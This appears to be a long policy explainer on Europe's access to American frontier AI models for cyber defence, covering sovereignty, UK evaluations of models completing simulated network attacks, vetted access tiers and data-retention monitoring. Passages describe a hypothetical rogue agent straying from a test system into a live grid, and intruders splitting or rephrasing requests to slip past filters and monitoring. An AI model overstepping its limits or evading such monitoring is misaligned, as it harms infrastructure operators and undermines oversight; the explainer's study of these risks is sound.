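# Security and control in Europe's access to frontier AI

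## What does Europe want from frontier AI, and who supplies it?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available or in development at a given time. They write software, answer questions across most fields of knowledge and carry out long tasks on a computer, and the strongest can find security flaws in other people's programs. American companies make almost all of the models that are best at finding these flaws. European governments want protection from such models and early use of them for defence. They also want no foreign company or government to be able to cut off their access, and the two aims often conflict. The main actors are the European Union (EU) and its 27 member states. The United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020, has taken a different course.

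EU leaders held their first strategic discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. Afterwards António Costa, who chairs their meetings as president of the European Council, called on Europe to make the most of AI's opportunities and control its risks, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026). The preparatory note for the meeting said Europe depends on outside suppliers for computing power, advanced models, semiconductors, cloud services and AI software, as InfoCom reported in *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). It also warned that cyber risks can reach critical infrastructure and essential services.

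### A power grid and an American model

An imaginary company runs a regional power grid in the EU, and its engineers use an American frontier model to search the grid's control software for flaws. An engineer sends code over the internet to a data centre, where chips process it using the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and send back an answer. Under this arrangement, called hosted access, the developer keeps the weights and the grid company has only an account and a password.

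Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it without its developer. Some developers publish the weights of their models, known as open-weight models, for anyone to download and run. The grid company could run such a model on its own servers. It would have to find the chips and staff, and the developer could no longer watch for abuse, but nobody abroad could switch the model off.

An account gives no such assurance. The developer can close it, replace the model with another version, or tighten the safeguards (the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests). The developer's government can order any of these changes. The power would stay on the morning after a cut-off, but the search for flaws would stop, while an attacker with a comparable model could keep searching. The harm also grows with use, because a company that has replaced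 people with the model to watch for intruders must find people to do that work again.

Technological sovereignty is the ability to use and govern a critical technology without a foreign company or state being able to withdraw it. The grid company with an account lacks this ability, while a company with its own copy of the weights has much of it, but only for that version of the model and only if it also controls the machines that run it.

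### Three demands for security

Most European documents put protection from attackers first. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how AI speeds up the discovery of flaws and reduces the skill, time and money an attack requires. The Commission expects frontier abilities to reach criminals as open models improve. A break-in at the grid company that once took a team of specialists may soon take fewer people and less time.

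A model can also do damage that nobody intends. Before the Dublin meeting, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, listed AI escaping human control among the risks for leaders to discuss, according to Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen*, a Romanian news report. The News International's *EU leaders convene at first AI summit to confront tech gap* linked the leaders' unease to a series of incidents with rogue AI agents, models that act through software tools with little supervision. Suppose the grid company lets an agent test its network, and the agent strays from the test system into the live one and trips a substation. Keeping criminals away from the model would not prevent this. Preventing such failures requires tests before release and firm limits on what an agent can touch.

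European governments also want the models for their own defence. The European Commission wants to use them to find and repair flaws in systems and to respond to attacks. In military defence, it also wants "sovereign AI capabilities" for sensitive uses. But intruders can use the same ability to find flaws. Officials call a technology "dual use" when it can serve both protective or civilian ends and attack or military ones. This creates a conflict between security demands, because restricting the strongest models to very few people would help prevent misuse but would also keep them from thousands of hospitals, banks and grid companies that could use early access to defend themselves.

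### Three demands for control

Assured supply means that a European organisation that has access will keep it. Worry about losing access became concrete in June 2026, when the US government cut off all foreign access to the most powerful models of the American developer Anthropic for two weeks (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). In December, von der Leyen told a meeting of technology companies in Paris that the United States and China had both restricted access to leading technologies over the past year, according to CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a group of independent experts, treats guaranteed access to frontier AI as crucial, whether through foreign models or a frontier model developed at home. It focuses mainly on foreign models because developing one at home would cost so much.

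Even a reliable supplier may set all the conditions of use, so governments also want a say in who qualifies for access, how long applicants wait, what the developer may record and which requests the safeguards block. The European Commission accepts that a developer may have good safety reasons to restrict a model with strong cyber abilities, but it objects that developers often do not disclose how they choose which organisations get access, and that these decisions are often made outside Europe.

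Finally, Europe wants to be able to do without any given supplier. Nigel Shadbolt, a member of the British government's Council for Science and Technology, told a conference in the Netherlands that European sovereignty means being able to choose and not being locked into a particular dependency. *Europe faces four major challenges in pursuit of AI sovereignty* (Shao, 2026), an analysis for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported his remarks with those of Mark Papermaster of the American chip company AMD, who also defined sovereignty partly as freedom to choose and combine technologies. That definition suits AMD, which has chips to sell in Europe. If sovereignty means freedom to choose, Europe need not make everything itself, and a grid company is already better off if it can move its work to another model within a week.

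How much a second supplier helps depends on who might cut off the supply. A second American model helps if the first developer raises its price or closes the account. It helps much less if the cutoff is ordered by the US government, which can give the same order to both developers. The demands for control can also conflict. A ten-year contract with one developer would make supply more secure, but it would be harder to leave after ten years of building habits and software around that developer's product.

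### Where the models and the machines come from

No frontier AI laboratory has its headquarters in the EU, as The Record noted in *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers whose models the US government restricted in 2026, are in San Francisco. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner. The EU's strongest candidate is the French company Mistral, but Hürriyet Daily News describes its technology as behind that of American and Chinese competitors. According to the European Commission, most of the leading organisations that test models for developers before release are also based outside the EU.

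Data centres matter almost as much as models, because even a European model, or an open-weight model that anyone may copy, has to run in one. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) tracks the cloud market, in which companies rent computing power over the internet. European providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed at about 15% since. Their revenues more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google took most of the growth. Those three now hold 70% of the market, while SAP and Deutsche Telekom, the largest European providers, have 2% each.

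Other estimates differ. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers Continue to Grow but Still Lose Market Share* (2022), an earlier edition of the same series, shows the European share falling from 27% to 13%. The Joint Research Centre's *Open but Not Powerless* (2025), a brief from the Commission's scientific service, puts the share of American firms in the EU market above 90%. This is inconsistent with Synergy's figures, which leave at most 85% for all non-European companies combined. Both Synergy editions show European providers losing roughly half their share, and that finding is safer to rely on.

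Europe's dependence extends beyond cloud services. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) repeats an estimate that the EU relies on non-EU providers for over 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. The EU makes only around 10% of the world's semiconductors. The Commission uses these numbers to argue for a large investment programme, so it has a reason to present them starkly, and a single percentage for everything digital reveals little about any one product. For the grid company, dependence varies by model. The Commission points out that models already available, including open ones, can do useful defensive work today. Dependence is most severe for the newest models, which find flaws that the others miss.

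### Who decides in Europe

Many bodies share authority over all this. The leaders of the member states, meeting as the European Council, set the general direction but do not pass laws. The Commission proposes laws and enforces some of them, including the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information about the most advanced models, ask for access to evaluate them, and require a developer to reduce risks. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover and, as a last step, have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market. The Commission can use these powers to make a model safer or keep it out of Europe, but not to make a developer sell to a European grid company.

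ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises and coordinates but does not supervise the developers of advanced models. It issues guidance, runs a European database of software flaws and is helping the Commission draft guidance on access to those models.

Member states do most of the practical work of protection. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's cybersecurity law for critical sectors, lists energy among 11 sectors of high criticality, and national authorities check whether companies in those sectors comply. Germany's central body is the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which answers to the interior ministry. France has the National Cybersecurity Agency (ANSSI), which works under the prime minister. Both agencies also protect their own government's networks, so they have a direct interest in obtaining the best models for finding flaws. Under the Treaty on European Union, national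 security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. A government can therefore make its own arrangements with an American developer for its armed forces or intelligence services, and the Commission cannot make them on its behalf.

The grid company answers to a national authority for its security under EU rules, while the Commission supervises the developer of the model the company uses. The developer and the American government decide whether the company may keep using the model.

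Britain has no law comparable to the AI Act and has less legal power over developers than the EU, but it has more experience examining their models. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government, and The Record calls the institute a reference point for state evaluation.

### How sovereignty became a goal

EU policymakers were talking about sovereignty before the current generation of AI models existed. In July 2019, von der Leyen included technological sovereignty in the political guidelines for her bid to become Commission president. She conceded that it might be too late to copy the largest cloud companies, but aimed for sovereignty in some critical technologies.

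For some years the EU's main strength was law. Its rules on data protection, online platforms and AI shaped what foreign companies did in Europe and sometimes beyond it. The Joint Research Centre considers this influence real but no longer sufficient, because without industrial capacity the EU may prescribe more than it can enforce. EU policy had begun to turn towards building that capacity in 2022, when the Commission proposed a European Chips Act to expand semiconductor production. In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made dependence on foreign technology a central theme of his report on European competitiveness. An action plan to build up computing power and skills for AI followed in 2025.

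European governments use the term "digital sovereignty" without agreeing on what it means. WIK's *Digital sovereignty*, a study of published positions in the EU, its member states and the United Kingdom, found no uniform concept. Some governments emphasised privacy, others cybersecurity or the strategic position of the state. In a 2025 joint declaration, the member states defined digital sovereignty as the ability to act autonomously and choose their own solutions freely, while working with global partners when possible. The Joint Research Centre quoted the declaration but still concluded that the EU lacked a clear, shared definition.

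In June 2026, the European Commission set out a more demanding definition of technological sovereignty: the ability to "develop, control and scale" the critical technologies on which Europe's economy, security and society rest, while spreading supply more widely and resisting foreign interference. A grid company that can choose among three good American models is doing fairly well by the member states' definition, but Europe has hardly begun to meet the Commission's. The Commission added that it did not mean isolation or protectionism. It also proposed a law that would grade cloud services by how sovereign they are, giving public buyers a standard they now lack. According to Digital Watch's *The EU’s Tech Sovereignty Package and the future of European digital power*, a service at level 4 would need full control over its software supply chain, with no interference from a third country.

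The Action Plan followed on 7 July 2026, the month after the American cut-off, and its opening pages set out both of Europe's aims. The European Commission says that frontier models can help defenders detect threats and respond to them faster, but that attackers will gain similar tools. It adds that these abilities come mainly from outside the EU and that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine who may have them. The Commission therefore considers access a question of sovereignty as well as security. It calls on Europe to take up the new tools without creating new strategic dependencies, and to strengthen its defences faster.

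The grid company probably could not obey both instructions at once. In the summer of 2026, the quickest way to find the worst flaws in its control software was through an account with an American developer, but each month of use would tie its staff and procedures more closely to that developer. In the meantime, the Commission proposes to use open models for what they can already do, obtain orderly access to foreign frontier models, and build European ones. It estimates that building them would require hundreds of billions of euros, only part of which could come from public money.

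## Why can the same model serve attackers and defenders?

Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws in software. Suppose the grid company's control software mishandles a certain kind of message, so that a stranger who sends one can take over the machine running it. The engineer who wants to repair the software and the intruder who wants to break in must both read the code, notice the mistake and check that it is real. Frontier models have become good at this work. They are dual use in a stronger sense than a lorry that can carry either food or shells, because attacker and defender want the same answer from the model until the flaw is confirmed.

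### From a flaw to a repair or a break-in

Defenders and attackers do different work once they have confirmed the flaw. A defender reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who write a correction, check that it breaks nothing else and publish it as an update, or patch. Every organisation using the software must then install the patch. An attacker writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the owner has not allowed. The attacker must also get the exploit to a target, move from the first machine to the valuable ones and avoid being noticed.

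In *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, Farrell (2026) writes that Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, can automate the two crucial steps of finding flaws and building exploits. The preamble to the AI Act, which Farrell quotes, lists even the discovery of flaws among "offensive cyber capabilities", although every defender needs to find flaws too.

Defenders write exploits too. Maintainers with hundreds of reports to review want proof that a flaw matters, and an exploit that works in a test laboratory is good proof. OpenAI described an example from its tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026. The company had the model write exploits for 20 serious, recently published flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. During the test the model found and used two more flaws that nobody had reported,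 and OpenAI began disclosing them to the maintainers for repair.

Attackers also use tools made for defenders. Since September 2026 they have attacked real organisations with software designed for authorised break-in tests, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whose warning O Liberal reported in *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*.

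### Why a filter often cannot tell them apart

A grid engineer gives the model some code and asks it to find the flaws and show that they are real. An intruder with a copy of the same code can send the same request, and the most useful answer will be the same. The two cases differ in who is asking, whether the owner has agreed, and whose machines the result will affect. The request need not mention any of this, and an intruder can falsely claim to work for the grid operator.

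A filter can still stop crude cases, such as a request to attack a system that plainly belongs to someone else. It can also block later stages of an attack, such as hiding the traces of a break-in. But stricter filters also hinder defenders. If the filter blocks all exploits, the engineer cannot prove that a flaw needs urgent repair, and if it blocks the search for flaws, the model loses most of its value to her. Developers therefore vet customers as well as requests, through the access programmes that European organisations want to join.

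### What the British tests measured

UK AISI has tested the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. Some of its tests are short puzzles in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden data. Others, known as cyber ranges, are simulated networks in which a model must carry out an attack with many stages.

One cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network that takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range built around operational technology, the computers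 that run physical equipment such as a grid company's switches. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems that come before the operational technology, so the failure does not prove that the model is weak at attacking such technology.

A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* had earlier reported 2 of 10. With so few attempts, luck could explain much of the rise from three successes to six. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version was stronger.

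UK AISI also estimates how long a task a model can finish alone. Its staff estimate how long a human expert would need for each of a set of short tasks, run the models on them, and calculate the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, that length was 16 minutes. They then fit an exponential curve to the results of the best models over time. In November 2025 they estimated that task length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 they put the doubling time at 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Task length grows nearly threefold in a year at the slower rate and nearly sixfold at the faster one, which would turn 16 minutes into about an hour and a half.

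The measurement is limited because UK AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, and only six tasks last eight hours or more. The newer Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test could not measure its limit. But leaving out any single earlier model changes the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The exact rate is uncertain, but both groups found that capabilities double in a matter of months and that the pace is increasing.

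By December UK AISI had a much harder range, Zero Energy, which, unlike its predecessors, contained no deliberately planted weak points. UK AISI spent five months on it, with help from the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The models started with a network connection but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in a fictional company's research division. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) counts 12 such runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

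Gains on real products look less complete. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how an outside evaluator tested the models on current off-the-shelf software and hardware, again without planting a flaw. The success rate on easy tasks rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra, but on medium tasks it rose only from 15% to 30%.

### What the tests leave out

No security team defended any of these ranges. In a real network, an intruder who tries every way in sets off alarms, and someone may disconnect the machine. UK AISI's spring ranges imposed no penalty for actions that would trigger an alert, so an attack that would have set off alarms scored as well as one that wouldn't. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but nobody was there to read the warnings during a run of 15 hours or more.

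Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits. UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. It had also switched off a Windows feature that protects login credentials, because the feature worked badly in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first.

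UK AISI still calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That describes the models fairly, since a bigger budget, better tools or a human guide could all improve their performance. It is less convincing as a forecast of break-ins, because the missing security team and the router error made the network easier to compromise than a well-run company's would be. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, similarly said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could on their own compromise some share of British company networks, given the security practices his agency commonly sees.

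The tests also measure only attack, and the evidence about defence comes from trials without comparable scores. In one, UK AISI staff spent two weeks using several frontier models to search a copy of their own research platform for faults. They found and fixed several, including one in their cloud set-up that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which ran a similar trial for the British government, cautions that a model with a high benchmark score will not necessarily do well in real use. This caution applies to both defence and attack.

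### Why repair lags behind discovery

UK AISI could fix its faults quickly because the people who found them also ran the platform. Fixing a flaw usually involves several parties. A manufacturer with many reports must decide which flaws to fix first, and its customers must then decide which updates to install first. A better model finds flaws faster but does little to shorten the testing, approvals and downtime that follow.

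The European Commission concludes that AI finds flaws faster than it helps repair them, which favours attackers. It considers patches harder to install than to write. Shared software components add to the work. The Commission cites an industry report in which 98% of the codebases examined contained open-source components, and 89% of energy-sector codebases had at least one flaw of high or critical risk. The maintainers of such components often have few resources, so ENISA is to pilot a scheme that matches them with sponsors who can lend staff, models or tools. The Commission also plans a competition to develop an AI system that helps with the whole repair process.

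Old, unrepaired flaws already cause much of the damage. Richard Horne, the NCSC's head, expects an unprecedented rise in incidents, but "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. He blames weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long and attackers can now find and exploit on a far larger scale. The attacks the NCSC has seen since September used no new flaws, and the attackers' advantage was speed and persistence at low cost.

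Publishing a patch also alerts attackers to the flaw. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that asks a model to turn known flaws into exploits, although OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training. Haigh now advises organisations to patch within hours, not days. This is hard for a grid company. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* notes that older operational systems can be difficult to patch at all. Operators are also reluctant to restart a substation's controls when winter demand is high.

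### Early access and the risk of each added user

Early access can let defenders repair a flaw before attackers know of it, but each new user might misuse the model or have their account stolen. As a hypothetical example, if 100 organisations each had a 1% chance of losing control of an account in a given year, independently of one another, the chance of at least one loss would be 63%. The NCSC reports that some attackers already reach AI models through illegal resellers of access. Organisations with a strong claim to early access are also attractive targets. The European Commission, for example, was recently the target of an AI-assisted attack, according to The Jakarta Post.

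The harm from a stolen account depends on what the user holds. A developer that notices the theft can close the account, but the thief may keep a list of unfixed flaws. Stolen model weights are worse because no one can take them back. Customers with hosted access never receive the weights, so adding more of them mainly raises the risk of misuse and stolen accounts.

Scholars of war use the term "offence-defence balance" for the relative ease of attacking and defending. Rebecca Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) argues that cyberspace has no single balance, because the outcome depends on the skills and technology of the particular organisations. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) models what happens when both sides invest more in finding software flaws. In the model, more investment helps attackers at first, then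 helps defenders once they are finding nearly every flaw an attacker could find.

A rough calculation shows why the same model can serve both attackers and defenders, and how slow repair changes the result. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently. A flaw is open to attack if attackers have found it and defenders have not repaired it.

| Attackers find | Defenders find | Open flaws if defenders repair all they find | Open flaws if they repair half |
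|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 90 | 95 |
| 50% | 50% | 250 | 375 |
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 495 |
| 10% | 90% | 10 | 55 |

If defenders repair every flaw they find, giving both sides better models raises the danger for a while and then lowers it. If they repair only half, the danger keeps rising. Giving defenders the better model first helps in both cases, but much more when they repair everything. In practice, two people using the same model will tend to find the same flaws. This favours defenders who have the model that attackers will later use, provided they repair the flaws they find.

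Early access is most useful to people who can act on it. A maintainer of widely used software can protect thousands of organisations with one repair, which may justify the risk of giving another account access. A company that cannot install the patches it already has would add to the risk and gain little.

### Defenders' lead time

Defenders' lead time is the time they have to find and repair flaws before attackers get a comparable model. For each organisation, it begins when the organisation gets access, so a hospital that waits three months for an account loses three months of it. It ends when attackers get similar capabilities, whether through a stolen copy, a resold account, a rival developer's less guarded product or an open-weight model.

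UK AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. The grid company might find its worst flaw in the first week of access, but if it can't shut down the affected substation until planned maintenance five months later, attackers may have a comparable model by then.

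## What forms of access exist, and who controls each?

A developer's terms determine how much of that time the grid company can use. The developer can keep a model to itself, share it with a few partners, offer it to customers who pass a check, or publish the weights for everyone. It gives up more control at each step, and it can easily withdraw access only while it alone holds the weights.

Developers once saw the choice mainly as one between publishing a model and withholding it. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse, and then published larger and larger versions until November. In 2020 it let customers use GPT-3 by sending text to its servers and receiving text back, but it kept the weights. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) named this practice, in which a developer keeps the weights and lets chosen users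 run the model under set conditions. Shevlane argued that the developer must limit what users do with the model and also stop them from removing the limits by altering or copying it. Both are easier with a cloud service than with software on the user's own machine. Shevlane was writing about safety, but structured access lets a developer shut out any user, not only criminals.

### Closed models and closed groups

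A model may help outsiders even if they cannot use it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company spent several weeks searching widely used software with Mythos Preview before announcing the model in April. The search found thousands of unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system common in firewalls. If the grid company has a firewall that runs OpenBSD, it got the repair without having an account. The grid company's own control software did not benefit, because Anthropic had no copy to search. While a model stays in-house, the developer alone decides whose software to examine.

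Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a closed group of partners access to Mythos Preview. It named 11 of them at the launch, all headquartered in the United States, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in free use. The announcement described a way to apply only for maintainers of open-source software.

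In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. The Financial Times reported that nine of the countries were European, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom (summarised in Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*), and that ENISA was among the new users (cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each new organisation had to meet the company's security requirements, and that the expansion followed weeks of work with partners, the security industry and the US government. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

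A regional grid company is far below that threshold, although the manufacturer of its control software might reach it. Starting with manufacturers spreads each repair most widely, but it leaves software that companies wrote or adapted for themselves until last, and an old power grid can have a lot of it.

Anthropic also partly controlled what members could tell outsiders. Quartz (2026) reported that the early terms restricted how partners shared the flaws they found, and that Anthropic loosened them in May amid pressure from American lawmakers. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, had written to Anthropic's chief executive that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks. Before the change, a grid company outside the group relied on members for warnings they were not entirely free to give.

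### Customers who pass a check

OpenAI admits far more users and varies the safeguards by user. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced two tiers of the programme formerly called Trusted Access for Cyber. Daybreak Blue gives defenders general models that refuse fewer requests, for work such as reviewing code and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, and covers authorised break-in tests and writing exploits.

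An individual who wants access to the Blue tier must prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Companies apply through a form. The identity-checking firm Persona then verifies the business, and OpenAI judges whether it is suitable, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Only organisations can apply for the Red tier. Signing a contract does not guarantee admission. Members may use either tier only for their own internal work. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect these checks to prevent all misuse.

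The two tiers differ greatly in how often the model complies with advanced requests. On OpenAI's own set of these requests, such as building chains of exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% under standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0%. The test measures compliance, not skill, and in another of OpenAI's tests the specialised model was worse than the general one at finding and reporting flaws. A grid company that mainly wants to find and repair flaws might therefore do well enough with Blue. But Blue reduces refusals only on some models. OpenAI keeps standard safeguards for Blue users on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so a company in the lower tier has to choose between a newer model and one that refuses less.

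Anthropic replaced its single level of vetted access with three in October 2026. Its conditions appear in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

- Defense Access covers the daily work of a security team, including confirming that a flaw is real. Individuals and organisations can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access covers authorised break-in tests and exploits, for up to 75 people in an organisation. Applicants need background checks on staff, among other controls, and Anthropic aims to decide in two weeks, though demand has slowed it down.
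- Specialized Access covers high-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids, for up to 25 people. It has no target time. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier.

Anthropic would expect the grid company to take Defense Access, since running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify anyone for more. To have its own team attack the grid's control systems as a hostile state might, the company would have to apply for Specialized Access. Anthropic reviews every such application "in depth in collaboration with the US government". The US government therefore helps decide who may use the model to test a European power grid, and the published rules give no European authority a similar role.

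In July, the Commission complained that developers did not disclose how they chose users. Anthropic's October rules address much of that complaint, because they list the evidence an applicant needs and let a rejected applicant try again after seven days. Anthropic still decides who gets access, and it can narrow or withdraw that access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

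Smaller operators often hire outside firms for security work. Anthropic can approve such a firm to use its models for clients, provided the firm's staff operate the model and review what the clients receive. One approved European firm could serve dozens of grid companies that would struggle to meet the conditions themselves, but all of them would be at risk if the firm lost its approval.

### One model in two versions

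Since June, Anthropic has sold the same underlying model to vetted organisations as Mythos and to any customer as Fable, which has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. At launch, Fable 5 could block a request in these fields or in chemistry and pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. The share could be much higher for a grid engineer, because nearly all of her sessions concern security.

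It is still unclear from the later versions how much she loses. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a test of scientific research. For a test of rediscovering known software flaws, Anthropic gives only the Mythos score, 89.6%. Price is becoming a smaller obstacle than permission. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) in April, and Mythos 5.2 costs $8.

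Some customers can get the stronger model's findings without general access to it. Anthropic's Claude Security scans code for flaws and suggests patches, and enterprise customers can run its scans on Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Limiting the model to one task leaves less room for misuse, although someone who had stolen a company's code could presumably try to scan it too.

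### One scan of the grid company's code

Suppose the grid company uses this product on its control software. The source code travels over an encrypted connection, but the provider's machines must decrypt it on arrival because methods for computing on encrypted data are still far too slow for a model of this size. The model traces messages through the program and looks for places where a stranger's input could do harm. It then returns a list of flaws, with the lines of code involved and suggested patches.

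By default, Anthropic then keeps the code and the list. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for both prompts and answers from Mythos and Fable. Anthropic then deletes them automatically, unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires the company to keep them. During that time, an American company holds a list of open flaws in a European power grid. An attacker would value this list more than the code, because they would not have to search the code for the flaws themselves.

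If a company can't repair the worst flaw until planned maintenance five months later, the record of a single scan will disappear long before the repair. But if the company scans every month, it renews the record each time, so a recent copy always exists.

Anthropic's employees cannot normally read these records. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* allows human review only through a controlled route, for example when an automated system flags possible harm. A small group of approved reviewers can then read the records, and each access is entered in a log they cannot alter. These limits are a serious protection against curious staff, but they probably protect the grid company less than most customers, because searching for exploitable flaws in power-grid software looks much like the misuse that the automated systems are meant to catch.

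### Why monitoring needs the records

Anthropic keeps the records because many attacks can't be detected from a single request. An intruder may send hundreds of variations of a forbidden question, hoping one gets past the filters. Or a thief with the grid company's password might ask about a network protocol on Monday and a login system on Tuesday, then request code on Thursday from a different account. Each request looks like routine work, so Anthropic can detect the pattern only if it still has the earlier ones.

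Many banks, hospitals and other regulated companies had bought zero data retention to protect confidentiality. Under these agreements, the developer processes a request and stores nothing. Forrester pointed out that Anthropic's 30-day retention rule overrode the agreements for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Many regulated customers found the models difficult to use on those terms.

In August, OpenAI presented an alternative to Anthropic's requirement for data logs, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts the two policies. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the system, called Private Safety Processing. The records stay on machines the customer controls, or on OpenAI's machines under encryption keys that only the customer has. Automated systems compare related requests and report the type and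 severity of a suspected problem to OpenAI without revealing the text. OpenAI can use this information to act against the account, and the customer can share more if it wants to appeal.

Anthropic followed with a similar plan, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer stores the records in its own cloud account under its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems check a rolling window of these records for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords, and send any warnings to the customer's staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer must find people to read those warnings. A regional grid company, unlike a large bank, may not have staff to do this at night.

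Both plans reduce the conflict by having software read data that foreign employees may not see. They work best when someone has stolen an honest customer's password. If the customer is a front for attackers, a warning sent only to the customer reaches the attackers, so Anthropic must rely more on checking customers before granting them access and on filters that screen each request as it arrives. The grid company must trust that the developer's software reports only what the developer promised.

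It would also have had little influence on the design. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers and consulted every American bank that regulators consider systemically important. Nearly all the companies it names are American. The new system was not generally available when Mythos 5.2 appeared in November. In the meantime, eligible members of the verification programme who already had zero retention could keep that arrangement for Mythos 5.2. A newcomer such as the grid company would start with the 30-day rule.

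### European hosting, encryption and the CLOUD Act

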